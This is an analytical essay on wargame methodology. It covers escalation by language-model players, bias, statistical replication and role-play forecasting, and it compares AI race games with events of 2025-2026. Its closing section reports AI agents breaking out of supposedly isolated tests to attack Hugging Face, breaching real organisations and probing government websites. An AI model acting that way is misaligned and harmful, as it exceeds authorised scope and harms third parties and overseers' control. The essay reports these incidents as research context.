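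### The dispute over why models escalate

Two essays in War on the Rocks offer competing explanations for why language models tend not to de-escalate in wargames. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) attributes this to the training text. The classic works on nuclear strategy deal with threats and resolve, and much less has been written about how to end a limited nuclear war or live with a defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it. Officials voice their doubts in private, so a model trained on public documents learns the threats but not the doubts.

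League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suspect that escalation comes from the game instead. They had models play two nuclear powers, Red and Blue, with a long-standing border dispute. When the players set their own goals, they avoided war, though they carried out nuclear demonstrations. When Red received new tactical nuclear weapons, the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. Then the designers ordered Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

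Each version had only a few runs, so the result does little more than justify a proper experiment. Unlike Payne's players, League and Dawson's had no assigned goals at first and could describe any move they liked. Either difference could have produced the calmer games.

One proposed experiment would use a single scenario and a fixed model version. The players would have either an assigned goal or one of their own, and would either choose moves from a menu or make free-form moves, giving four kinds of game. With 100 runs of each, the results could be interpreted roughly as follows.

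| Where nuclear use is common | Likeliest cause |
|---|---|
| In both kinds of game with an assigned goal | The goal |
| In both kinds of game with a menu | The menu |
| Only where players have both | The combination |
| In all four | The model's disposition, or the scenario |

Comparing the 200 games with an assigned goal to the 200 without one would measure the goal's effect to within about 10 percentage points. That is accurate enough if the true effect is close to the difference between Payne's results and those of the first two Red and Blue games. The people who classify the free-form moves shouldn't know which goal the players had.

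Researchers would have to repeat all four kinds of game with other models and other crises to separate a model's disposition from the effects of the scenario. To test Panda and Reddie's explanation, they would have to change the text a model has learned from. They could take two copies of an open model, train one further on histories of successful de-escalation and the other on the same amount of unrelated text, and compare how they play. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) changes the language of the prompt instead, which is easier. It notes that Payne's games were all in English, and examines whether the cultural associations of another language, such as Japanese, can make a model more restrained.

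Both explanations could be right. An order to win may cause the escalation, while the training text determines which means the models use. Human teams given the same order might also use nuclear weapons, in which case the behavior would not be peculiar to models. Having a few human groups play two of the four kinds of game would help to settle this. Until then, anyone who puts models into an AI race game should expect the victory conditions to act as an assigned goal.

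### Models in the AI race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative test of models in the race itself. It uses a far simpler game than Intelligence Rising. In every round, two companies each choose safe development, which moves them forward by 1, or unsafe development, which moves them forward by 1.5. Unsafe development also earns more in each round, 2.4 rather than 1 against a safe rival and 2 rather than 0.6 against an unsafe one. After the fifth round and each later one, there is a 20 per cent chance that the game ends, so the players can't plan for a last turn. The average game lasts nine rounds.

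The company that is ahead at the end wins a prize of 100, or half of it in a tie. But a winner may lose everything, including what it earned along the way. The chance of this is the maximum risk, set at 10, 60 or 90 per cent, multiplied by the share of rounds in which the company chose unsafe development. With the maximum at 60 per cent, a winner that chose unsafe development in a third of the rounds has a 20 per cent chance of losing everything. The loser always keeps its earnings.

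These rules give the following average payoffs to a company that makes the same choice in every round.

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival | Both unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 5 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 5 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 5 | 7 |

At 10 per cent, a company has no reason for restraint. At 60 and 90 per cent, a company does best to match its rival's choice to be safe or unsafe, so its decision depends on what it expects the rival to do. The same is true in the RAND model by Abraham and colleagues when the shared danger is large.

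Pham and colleagues compared 420 records of play from seven models with 340 from people in an earlier experiment. Over the first five rounds, people chose unsafe development 56 per cent of the time. The rate was 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano, 22 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 per cent for Claude Opus 5, and between 73 and 83 per cent for the three Gemini models. An organiser who used a Gemini model to play one company and a Claude model to play the other might conclude that one company was reckless, when the difference came from the choice of models.

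GPT-5.4-nano came very close to the human average, at 54 per cent, but it didn't play like the people. A clustering program grouped the records into eleven common patterns of play and left out the unusual ones. The people's games included all eleven patterns, but only about half of GPT-5.4-nano's games fit any of them. All of Claude Opus 5's games fit two patterns, both beginning with two safe moves. The models played against copies of themselves, which probably explains some of this narrowness, because two copies of a cautious model will both open cautiously.

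The players also reacted to different things. People and Claude Sonnet 5 responded mainly to their opponent's previous move, while GPT-5-nano responded more to who was ahead and two Gemini models more to the risk level. A model that hardly reacts to its rival is unsuitable for a game meant to show how companies would respond to a rival's safety pledge, even if its choices are similar to people's on average.

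Role prompts had a strong effect here, unlike in Lamparth and colleagues' experiment. In races with three to five companies and no assigned personality, GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 20 per cent of the time when it was leading and 33 per cent when it was last. With a risk-loving personality, the order reversed, to 63 per cent when leading and 50 per cent when last. Designers therefore can't assume that a personality prompt has no effect, or that it makes a player equally bolder whether it is leading or last.

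A model can also make a valid move without keeping track of the game. Pham and colleagues checked this with a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 per cent of the time. In a related test, they replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q. Six ways of telling the story changed the model's play when P meant safe, but none did when Q meant safe, although the game was identical. The larger models may well keep track better, but the paper's main audit doesn't cover them. An organiser can run a similar check in a few minutes by asking each model, before it plays, to work out the score of a finished game.

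### Repetition and bias

The usual argument for using language models as players is that they can play many games, and repetition does reduce random variation. If a model uses nuclear weapons in half of 1,000 independent runs, the true rate for that model in that game is probably within about 3 percentage points of 50 per cent. Payne's 21 games leave a much wider range. If they are treated as independent, a result seen in 20 of them is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 76 to almost 100 per cent. The 329 turns don't narrow the range much, because each turn depends on the ones before it.

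But more runs don't make a model resemble the people it stands in for. League and Dawson compare the problem to a butcher's thumb on the scale: weighing the same steak a hundred times gives a precise but wrong answer. Suppose officials would use nuclear weapons in 30 per cent of such crises and the model does so in 50 per cent. The typical error of the estimate is

√(b² + p(1 − p)/n)

where b is the model's lean (here 0.2), p is its own rate (0.5) and n is the number of runs.

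| Runs | Sampling error (95% margin) | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±10 points | 20.6 points |
| 1,000 | ±3 points | 20.1 points |
| 10,000 | ±1 point | 20.0 points |

Increasing the number of runs from 100 to 10,000 reduces a 20-point error by about half a point. The larger study may do more harm, because its one-point margin of error makes the result look trustworthy.

Using several models helps if their biases differ, as they clearly do in the AI race game. But if three models lean 30, 20 and 10 points towards escalation, their average is still 20 points too high. If Panda and Reddie are right about the training text, most models share part of this bias, and adding another model trained on the same text won't reveal it. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* raises a similar concern that if every government adviser uses the same company's model, they will all get the same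 view of the world.

Models are more useful for comparing two versions of a game. If a model's rate of aggression is 20 points too high both with and without a hotline between the two governments, subtracting one rate from the other cancels the error. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) uses models this way, to see how they respond to changes such as the number of powers or the ability to communicate, and doesn't claim that they mirror human leaders. But the error cancels only if it is the same in both versions. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. If officials are less sensitive to deadlines, the comparison would exaggerate the effect of a deadline on them.

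Some of a model's biases come from material it memorized in training. In Napoleonic games that League and Dawson ran, France always invaded Russia in 1812, regardless of what had happened earlier in the game. A model playing the AI race may similarly have been trained on *AI 2027* and the arguments about it, and may repeat that plot instead of responding to the other players. A designer could test for this by giving the model a world in which the plot makes no sense, such as one where China is two years ahead, and checking whether the American company still takes the lead.

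### Keeping people in charge of the decisions

Panda and Reddie argue that games played only by models are not really wargames, because a wargame is a way to study human judgement. League and Dawson would count them as wargames, since governments will probably make more of their decisions with AI. The disagreement matters less in practice, because the choice of players depends on the question being studied. People should play the president if the question is what a president would do, and a model should play an adviser if the question is what it would advise the president to do.

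The George Mason game suggests that such an adviser can be useful. At each turn, GPT-4 produced a long list of recommendations, including evacuation plans and a campaign to counter Chinese propaganda. The human council had not considered these, and its members said afterwards that they would probably have adopted many of them if somebody had suggested them. But GPT-4 ignored some questions completely. To see how much the advice influences players, an organiser can ask them to write down their own choices before they read it.

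Panda and Reddie propose several other uses for language models that leave the decisions to people. Before a game, a model can look for contradictions in the scenario and prepare answers to questions that players are likely to ask. During the game, it can help a team think through how its opponent might respond. Afterwards, it can search hundreds of pages of notes for moments when players didn't do what they had said they would. An analyst can check each of these moments against the notes, which isn't possible with a model's guess about what a real president would do.

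The US Naval War College tested AI analysis in Global 21, the largest wargame in its history, with more than 700 participants over nine 20-hour days. Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk report that people made the decisions, while simulation software helped work out which ships had found each other. Analysts also fed the game's data into MAGE, an AI system developed by the Air Force Wargaming Institute, which suggested findings during play. The analysts kept MAGE's findings separate from their own and compared the two afterwards. This comparison is a stricter check than RAND's review of the AI summary of its economic games.

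Compton and colleagues wrote that the tools were improving but "not yet sufficient to handle the complexity of wargame data". The tools had trouble recognising which individual decisions mattered and connecting information from different sources. The software also needed more computers, specialists and space. If a simulation takes an hour to run, designers may be tempted to plan the turns around it, even when the players need a different pace.

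An AI race game with a dozen players produces far less data, so the same check takes little work. One analyst and one AI tool can each independently list the ten decisions that most shaped the outcome. Where the lists differ, the organisers can check the recording and ask the players.

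## Testing whether a result would recur

An analyst who can list the ten decisions that shaped one game doesn't know whether the next game would go the same way. Reports often imply that it would by saying that something happens "in most games". A result is replicable if the same organisers would see it again by running the same game with similar players. It is robust if it also occurs in games with other rules, and externally valid if real governments and companies would behave that way. Repeating one game can only show that a result is replicable.

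### The same game again

In 43 games of Intelligence Rising, as Gruetzemacher and colleagues report, no team put off deploying its system because of safety concerns. That doesn't mean no team ever would. Suppose each game has a chance p of producing such a delay. If the games are independent, the chance of seeing no delay in n games is (1 − p)^n. The usual upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

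p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 43 games, the bound is just under 7 per cent, or about one game in 15. If the true rate were any higher, a set of 43 games would include at least one delay more than 95 per cent of the time. Facilitators offered the option of waiting in almost all the games, but not every one. With 40 offers, the bound would still be about 7 per cent.

The games weren't independent, though. Three people ran them all, and a facilitator who makes waiting sound like a serious option in one game probably does so in the next. Statisticians allow for this by working out how many independent games would carry the same information:

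effective games = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of games per facilitator, and ρ is the correlation between two games with the same facilitator. ρ is 0 if those two games are no more alike than any other pair, and 1 if they always turn out the same. If three facilitators split the 43 games evenly, m is 14.3. If ρ is 0.2, the 43 games give as much information as about 12 independent games, and the bound rises to about 22 per cent. Both the 0.2 and the even split are assumptions, but the three facilitators ran different numbers of games and shared some of them.

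| Assumed correlation | Effective number of games | Upper bound on the rate of delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43 | 7% |
| 0.05 | 26 | 11% |
| 0.2 | 12 | 22% |
| 0.5 | 6 | 39% |
| 1 | 3 | 63% |

Nobody can use this finding to estimate the correlation between games run by the same facilitator, because every game had the same result. The facilitators could estimate it from an outcome that varied, such as preventive attacks, if they counted how many happened under each facilitator. Running more games with the same three facilitators would help little. At a correlation of 0.2, three facilitators could not provide more information than 15 independent games, however many they ran, whereas ten facilitators running four games each would provide as much as 25.

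A claim that something happened in "most games" also needs a count. Even if the true rate were one half, chance would often produce a small majority. To reject that rate at the 5 per cent level, the event has to occur in at least 28 of 43 independent games, or 10 of 12. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that companies outpaced governments in most games but don't give a number, so readers can't apply this test.

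### Games as experiments

Organisers can count how often something happens in a game, but to learn why it happens they need an experimental wargame, a stricter version of the alternative conditions game. They change one feature, randomly assign groups to the two versions and decide beforehand what they will measure.

Suppose an organiser wants to know whether teams attack more when they can see a rival's progress, and runs one version of the game with progress visible and one with it hidden. If officials play one version and students the other, any difference may come from the players, so the organiser should assign players by coin toss. The organiser also has to define what counts as a preventive attack before the first game. Otherwise, they may be tempted to count a minor hack as an attack in one version and as espionage in the other.

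The measure should be chosen in advance because the more measures someone compares, the more likely it is that at least one will differ by chance. Facilitators of Intelligence Rising ranked eleven themes after a game. If someone compared two sets of identical games on eleven unrelated themes, testing each at the 5 per cent level, the chance of finding at least one "significant" difference would be 43 per cent.

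Few wargames meet these conditions. Letchford, Epifanovskaya and colleagues note in *Experimental Wargaming with SIGNAL* that wargames have often been one-offs built for exploration. League and Dawson write in War on the Rocks that most of the supposedly analytic games they reviewed lacked adequate statistics and enough control runs.

The largest exception is Reddie and Goldblum's *Evidence of the unthinkable* (2023), a study of whether nuclear weapons with smaller or more specialised effects make nuclear use more likely. In their online game, SIGNAL, three players run fictional countries and compete over five rounds for resources, infrastructure and territory. Two of the countries have nuclear weapons. In 209 games these were all high-yield, and in 216 the same two countries also had low-yield weapons and weapons designed to knock out electronics. Fixed rules settle every outcome, so no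 facilitator's habits could make the games alike.

Reddie and Goldblum's regression results imply that players used nuclear weapons in about 73 per cent of games, with or without the extra weapons. The margin of error is roughly 8 percentage points either way, so the study rules out a large effect but not a modest one. Leaving out the final round, when nobody could retaliate, lowers the figures to 61 per cent without the extra weapons and 66 per cent with them, a gap that could be due to chance. So in roughly one game in ten, players used nuclear weapons only in the last round. Few studies indicate how large this last-turn problem is.

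Reddie and Goldblum also ran the analysis with each of the 850 nuclear-armed players as a separate observation. For nuclear use at any point, the estimated effect is identical and the standard error falls from 0.218 to 0.154, as it would if someone had entered every game twice. The second analysis therefore seems to make the estimate look more precise without adding information. It doesn't change their conclusion, but the same practice could be seriously misleading in a report on an AI race game, which might count 43 games as 172 "team decisions".

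Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, kept more of the discussion found in an ordinary wargame. Their 580 players formed 115 teams, each acting as the cabinet of a fictional state in two crises with an equally strong nuclear rival. The researchers randomly assigned teams a cyber exploit (a way to hack the rival's nuclear command system), knowledge that their own system was vulnerable, both, or neither.

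Schneider and colleagues found that vulnerability gave teams no immediate incentive to strike first, although many scholars had expected vulnerable teams to do so for fear of losing their weapons. These teams tended instead to let lower-ranking commanders or automated systems launch the weapons, which raises the risk of an accident. Having an exploit was more dangerous, because it made teams overconfident and readier to attack the rival's nuclear forces.

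In RAND's Cyber Surprise exercise, players wanted to use their access to Chinese networks before they lost it, but RAND had no comparison group without access. Schneider and colleagues had one, though their game was about a nuclear crisis rather than an AI race. Their result makes it more plausible that access itself encourages aggression.

### What an experiment costs

Suppose that preventive attacks occur in 30 per cent of games when teams can't see each other's progress, and in 60 per cent when they can. An organiser who wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level needs, in each condition,

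n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

games, where p₁ is 0.3, p₂ is 0.6 and p̄ is their average, 0.45. The answer is about 42 games per condition, or 84 in all. With ten players and four hours a game, that comes to 3,360 hours of people's time. The 43 games of Intelligence Rising took almost four years, so at that pace the experiment would take nearly eight.

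Doubling the rate of attacks is also a very large effect. To detect a rise from 30 to 45 per cent, the organiser would need 163 games per condition. An experiment with five games per condition will probably miss a real effect, and people may then cite it as evidence that no effect exists.

Two design choices let an organiser learn more from the same number of games. One is to have each facilitator run both versions equally often. If each of three facilitators runs 14 games of each version, their habits affect both versions equally and largely cancel out of the comparison, so the correlation that weakened the finding about delay matters much less. The other is to test two features at once, as Schneider and colleagues did with 115 teams in four conditions. Comparing one condition with another, with about 29 teams in each, could detect a rise from 30 to about 66 per cent. But to measure the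 effect of an exploit, they could compare all the teams that had one with all those that didn't, about 58 on each side, and detect a rise from 30 to about 56 per cent.

The other way to save money is to make the game shorter and simpler. SIGNAL reached 425 games because people could play it in a web browser, and many players came through Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. An AI race game built that way would have to drop most of the negotiation and improvised plans that make Intelligence Rising interesting.

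### A different design and different people

Even a well-run experiment's result may depend on its design. Reddie and Goldblum checked this by surveying 208 people on the same question. The respondents advised a leader through three stages of a crisis: a rival's plan for a military base, a cyberattack of unknown origin and a nuclear threat. This time the extra weapons had a big effect, with about 33 per cent of respondents recommending nuclear use without them and 64 per cent with them.

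Survey respondents could choose as many options as they liked, which made it easy to recommend a nuclear weapon. When Reddie and Goldblum counted only each person's top choice, the figures fell to about 9 and 15 per cent, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. In the game, most groups used nuclear weapons anyway, which left less room for an increase. Neither design is clearly right, but someone who had seen only the survey would have been far too confident that the weapons lower the threshold for nuclear war.

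The finding that no team delayed deployment has not been tested in a comparable way. A useful test would give teams a way to win without deploying and be run by someone other than the game's designers. Gruetzemacher and colleagues would like other groups to build such games and people outside Europe and North America to play them. If teams still did not delay deployment in a game designed by people who doubt that AI is dangerous, the result would be hard to attribute to the rules of Intelligence Rising. A second game by designers who share its assumptions would add much less evidence.

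Running more games or trying more designs can't show whether presidents would act as the players did, but it can help to compare players who are closer to real decision-makers with players who are further away. In SIGNAL, having more players with national security experience made little difference to whether a game turned nuclear, but each such player raised the odds that somebody used a high-yield weapon by about 40 per cent. That result may be luck, because it was one significant result among many comparisons, and working in national security is very different from serving in a cabinet. If students, junior analysts and former ministers all behaved alike, it would be more reasonable to expect the same of serving ministers.

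### The case against counting

Some wargamers think this whole approach rests on a misunderstanding of what games are for. Rubel (2006), who chaired the wargaming department at the US Naval War College, argues in *The Epistemology of War Gaming* that analysts should treat a game's data as artificial military history. He advises them to trace why each event happened, as a historian would, and to attach no significance to how often it happens.

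Rubel's best argument is that similar events can have different causes. Several ships of the same type might sink in each of two naval games, one that tests the ships' defences and another in which the umpires sink ships on purpose to see how the players' headquarters handles the reports. Adding up the losses would suggest a weakness that may not exist. Rubel also describes a military organisation that gave findings more weight the more often they appeared across games. The findings were really comments from senior experts, and the same experts repeated them from game to game.

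He adds that games run by umpires can't show who would win, because umpires often decide what situation the next move requires and then work out how the players could have reached it. Facilitators decide much of what happens in AI race games, so many of their endings have the same problem.

A single game can also matter more than an average. Before the Battle of Midway in 1942, the Japanese fleet's staff tested their plan in a wargame. Someone asked what would happen if American carriers ambushed the Japanese carriers during the attack on the island. The planners seem to have ignored the question, and didn't send out more search aircraft, because their plan relied on surprise. American carriers then ambushed the fleet. The risk of an ambush justified precautions after one game, whether or not it would have come up in most others.

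Rubel is right about games that differ in purpose and design, but an experiment removes those differences. If two versions of a game have the same rules, scenario and umpires, these can't explain why teams attack more in one of them. His warning that players are more aggressive than real commanders also matters less here, because comparing the versions cancels any bias that is the same in both, as it does with language models.

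Others reply that strict rules don't have to make a game shallow. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent*, which proposes experimental games about AI and nuclear risk, cites chess as an example because its fixed rules leave plenty of room for creativity.

Rubel himself accepts experiments on one subject, command and control. Officers in a game only pretend to fight, but they actually pass messages, misread reports and wait for orders, so researchers can study this behaviour as they would any other. AI race games also contain real behaviour. Players negotiate against the clock, and in the online game described earlier an American player signed a treaty without noticing that a line was missing. An experiment on whether a deadline makes people miss changes to a text would need far fewer assumptions than one on whether China would attack a data centre.

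The dispute is therefore mostly about which claims need repeated games. One game is enough to show that a plan has a gap, if someone can confirm the gap outside the game. Showing that something usually happens, or that one thing causes another, takes repeated games and a comparison.

### A checklist for reading a game report

1. What did the analysts count? Players on one team, and teams in one game, influence each other, so the number of separate games (or of separate teams, if they never met) is usually the one that matters.
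2. In how many games could the event have happened? "No team waited" means little if only three teams had the chance.
3. Who made the rulings? Many games under one or two facilitators are worth far fewer than they seem.
4. Did the players choose the outcome? If it came from a rule, a dice roll, a scripted event or a hint from the facilitator, it says little about the players.
5. What is the comparison? A report that blames secrecy for the attacks should include similar games without secrecy, with chance deciding who played which.
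6. When did the analysts choose their measures? A striking pattern that they found afterwards is an idea for the next experiment.
7. If the report found no effect, how large an effect could it have missed?
8. Who played, and whose part did they play? Look especially at who played China.
9. Has anyone found the same thing with a different game, preferably one by designers with different views?
10. Who paid, and does the report contain anything they wouldn't have wanted to hear? Rubel warns that contractors who hope for more work have a reason to leave it out.

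## Checking games against what happened

Only real events can show whether a game's result would happen outside the game. There are no past cases of AGI to compare with, but researchers have tested role-play on ordinary disputes whose outcomes they already knew.

### How well role-play forecasts

In *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (2002), Kesten Green, then at Victoria University of Wellington, compared three ways of predicting what the parties to a conflict will decide. He used six real conflicts that participants were unlikely to recognise, including a nurses' strike and a pay dispute in American football. All participants worked from the same descriptions and chose from the same lists of possible decisions.

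Some participants, many of them students, read about a conflict and picked the most likely decision unaided. Twenty-one game theorists did the same using their expertise. The role-players, mostly students, each took one part and negotiated with the others, usually for an hour or less. Each group's decision counted as its forecast. The role-playing groups chose the real decision 64 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent for the game theorists and 28 per cent for the unaided participants. Guessing would have been right 27 per cent of the time.

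Three years later, *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) dropped one conflict in which the parties never dealt with each other and added three conflicts of the kinds that game theorists had chosen to study. The table gives the share of correct forecasts.

| Conflict | Guessing | Unaided judgement | Game theorists | Role-play |
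|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists and their government | 17% | 5% | 6% | 29% |
| American football pay | 25% | 13% | 29% | 60% |
| Selling appliances through supermarkets | 33% | 15% | 23% | 75% |
| Telecoms takeover | 25% | 29% | 0% | 40% |
| Steel company's investment | 33% | 35% | 22% | 59% |
| Employee's grievance over pay | 25% | 35% | 43% | 60% |
| Iraq and Syria over river water | 33% | 51% | 75% | 90% |
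| Nurses' pay | 33% | 64% | 50% | 82% |
| Average | 28% | 31% | 31% | 62% |

Role-play did best in all eight conflicts. If it were no better than asking game theorists, it would have an even chance of beating them in each conflict and a 1 in 256 chance of beating them in all eight. But the sample size is eight, because the 560 forecasts people made were all about the same eight conflicts.

A single group's forecast was still wrong more than a third of the time. When Green used the most common decision among all the groups that had played a conflict, the forecast was right in seven cases out of eight. Running an AI race game only once gives a single group's forecast, which is the less reliable kind.

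Analysts who can't assemble players often try to imagine themselves in each party's position instead. Green and J. Scott Armstrong, a forecasting researcher at the Wharton School, tested this method on nine conflicts in *Role Thinking* (2011). Naval postgraduate students who thought through the roles were right 31 per cent of the time and second-year students 33 per cent, compared with 28 per cent for guessing. Groups that acted out the same conflicts were right 60 per cent of the time. The advantage therefore seems to come from people reacting to one another, which fits Schelling's argument for games.

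Most of this evidence comes from two people who favour the method. Armstrong and his colleagues had collected much of the role-play data that Green used in 2002. In *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment* (2002), Armstrong discloses that he had told Green the journal would accept the paper if Green responded reasonably to reviewers' concerns. Armstrong argues that the design favoured the game theorists, who had volunteered for the task. He would like someone who believes in game theory to repeat the study. Another critic, Bolton, objected that designing a role-play already takes some knowledge of game theory, according to a summary of the debate, *Game Theory, Game Theorists, University Students, Role-Playing, and Forecasting Ability* (2016).

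The lists of options are a bigger problem for applying the results to AI. For six of the eight conflicts, researchers compiled the list after the conflict ended. Someone who knows the outcome may leave out a plausible option that would have misled the players. Designers of AI race games don't know the outcome, and their players can try almost anything.

A race game also involves many decisions in a row. If players had a 62 per cent chance of getting each of five successive decisions right, they would get all five right only 9 per cent of the time. Green's groups forecast only what people would agree to, whereas the ending of a race game usually depends on whether an AI system is safe, which is settled by the facilitator or a dice roll. His results are a reason to take the negotiations in a race game seriously, but they don't make how the game ends more credible.

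### Famous games and their sequels

People who believe games can forecast more than a pay dispute usually cite military examples. American officials played the Sigma games on Vietnam between 1962 and 1967. *The Wargames That Prophesized America’s Defeat in Vietnam* (Schneider and Ganz, 2024) reports that the games kept ending in a long, costly war that bombing could not win, even with different players, rules and scenarios.

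In the game of April 1964, General Earle Wheeler led the team that played North Vietnam. The press article *1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam* quotes a former State Department official, who recalled that the team responded to American pressure by pouring more troops into the south. In this game, at least, Americans played an adversary well. But the archive record of the Joint War Games Agency's *Sigma I-64 Final Report* lists the game as freely adjudicated, so umpires had a large say in how much the bombing achieved. General Curtis LeMay, who wanted to bomb the north, complained that the Sigma games gave too little weight to air power. He was wrong about the war, but his complaint raised a fair question about the umpires' rulings.

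The Hoover Institution goes further and claims that the games accurately predicted the dates on which the United States would start bombing and land marines at Da Nang. Judging this claim would require knowing whether the players chose those dates or the designers wrote them into the scenario, and how many other dated events in the games never happened. Sizer (2025), in a presentation to wargamers, calls the games "indicative not predictive" and notes that the files of one game from 1965 are still unreleased.

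It is also unclear how much the games added to what people already expected. Ford writes in *The US Decision to Go Big*, a CIA history, that policymakers ignored both war games and intelligence judgements that didn't support their enthusiasm for bombing, so some analysts had reached similar doubts without playing. But John McCone, the CIA director, and George Ball of the State Department both recorded that playing the games had lowered their confidence in bombing.

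In the Japanese games before Midway, according to a memoir by two officers, Fuchida and Okumiya, an umpire rolled dice and ruled that American land-based bombers had scored nine hits and sunk two carriers. Admiral Ugaki, who was presiding, reduced the hits to three. One carrier still counted as sunk, but it was back in play for the next stage. In the battle, bombers from the island hit no carriers, and aircraft from American carriers sank four. The umpire's ruling was therefore wrong about which aircraft would sink the carriers, though people often retell it as a correct prediction that an admiral overruled. Officers who had believed it might have prepared for the wrong attack.

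In 2026, Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz after the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Former officials told The New York Times that players in American wargames had repeatedly expected this. The Philadelphia Inquirer also ran the report, as *War games and warnings on Strait of Hormuz went unheeded by Trump* (2026). But Pentagon planners had assumed that Iran would mine the strait, which would have stopped its own tankers too. Iran relied mainly on missiles and drones, and its oil kept moving for weeks.

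Whether the players were right also depends on what counts as a major attack. American aircraft bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and Iran did not try to close the strait. Kenneth Pollack, a former CIA analyst who has run several such games, thinks it did so in 2026 because the United States was trying to overthrow its government. If the players predicted that Iran would respond this way to any major attack, they were wrong in 2025 and right in 2026, but a prediction limited to attempts to overthrow the government would fit both years. The article relies on participants' memories, so readers can't check how the players worded their prediction.

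In Millennium Challenge 2002, a large American military exercise, a retired marine general named Paul Van Riper played the enemy and destroyed much of the American fleet with missiles and small boats. Old Salt Blog's *Trump’s War on Iraq* recounts that the organisers then restored the fleet, restarted the exercise and restricted what he could do until the American side won. An essay in Just Security argues that the 2026 war with Iran repeated the exercise. But the essay also reports that Iran lost most of its conventional fleet before it could put to sea, and gained its leverage by frightening merchant ships. Both cases show a weaker side using cheap weapons well, but Iran's advantage did not come from destroying an American fleet, which was the main event of the exercise.

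All these games are famous because of what happened next. Suppose that armed forces and think tanks play 500 games, each with one striking event that has a 2 per cent chance of coming true by luck. About ten games will look prophetic, and people will write about those ten. Judging the method would also require the other 490, but many such games are classified or were never written up, and few journalists would want to write about a game whose war never happened.

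### The pace of AI progress

Intelligence Rising has one apparent success, its deliberately fast timeline, which proved closer to events than its designers' own estimates. The designers deserve only some credit, since they didn't think that speed was the most likely. Gruetzemacher and colleagues admit that, despite years of simulating rapid progress, they were unprepared for their own gut reactions when it reached a real product with little warning.

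*AI 2027*, which drew partly on tabletop exercises, allows a stricter check because it gives dates and numbers. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated very roughly that measurable progress had run at 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. If that pace held, a development the scenario places two years after its publication would take about three.

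The forecasters were grading their own forecast of technology. The exercises are more about how governments and companies respond to the technology, and the scenario places its most dramatic responses in 2027, so a grading of 2025 can't test them. The pace still matters for anyone who runs the exercise on the scenario's timetable. At 65 per cent of the pace, a round that covers three months in the game would correspond to more than four and a half months in reality. Governments would have about 50 per cent more time to negotiate, so some negotiations in the game may fail because players have too little time.

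### Game results and recent events

Several events of 2025 and 2026 resemble events in AI race games. One is the letter in which OpenAI's lobbyist used DeepSeek's success to argue for less regulation. This fits the finding that companies use the race to bargain with their government, though companies lobbied for lighter rules long before anyone played these games.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack. Anthropic's models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency. These breaches fit the designers' assumption that AI systems may act outside the limits set for them. They don't show whether real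 governments steal AI models and research from their rivals as constantly as governments in the games do. Such theft is hard to check because a government that succeeds has good reason to hide it.

Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused part of its training for two weeks, and the Associated Press reported in September that it had paused training of its latest models after agents probed US government websites. In Intelligence Rising, company teams talk about safety but put most of their talent into the next capability. The pauses contradict a broad reading of this result, that companies never slow down for safety. But they barely test whether companies put most of their talent into capabilities, because a turn in the game covers two years and a two-week pause is 2 per cent of that. The later pause has no announced end date. If it lasted most of a year while rivals kept training, it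 would be much stronger evidence against the games.

Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This decision doesn't test the finding that no team ever delayed deployment for safety reasons, because that finding concerns radically transformative AI, and a team that waits at that point may lose the whole race. OpenAI held back one product and could keep offering the previous version, GPT-6 Astra.

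Company leaders have also called for a slower race. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with him, according to the news agency ANI. Ten days later, Anthropic released a new model, Claude Opus 5.5, Reuters reported. So far this fits the games, in which companies urge safety on everyone and keep developing. But Anthropic also committed to admitting outside evaluators without waiting for its rivals, and OpenAI promised to match it. Players rarely bothered with audits, so if the evaluators get real access, the companies will have acted differently from the players in this respect.

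On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, according to NDTV Profit, and came two months after the attack on Hugging Face. This fits the finding that governments react late and weakly. But the game's rules give governments only two actions a turn, so governments may be slow in the game for different reasons than in Washington. On 4 October, Trump named Jay Clayton to head a "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo. It is too early to know what effect that will have.

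Axios reported that the United States and China agreed in late September to hold a dialogue about AI, and that the American side also announced a channel for reporting AI incidents. In most games, the two governments fail to agree on terms for slowing down. The dialogue neither supports nor contradicts that result, because it is not an agreement to slow down. The news is more relevant to RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, whose players wanted a back channel to Beijing before a crisis. If the new channel works, a government could repeat the exercise with it included and see whether players give different advice.

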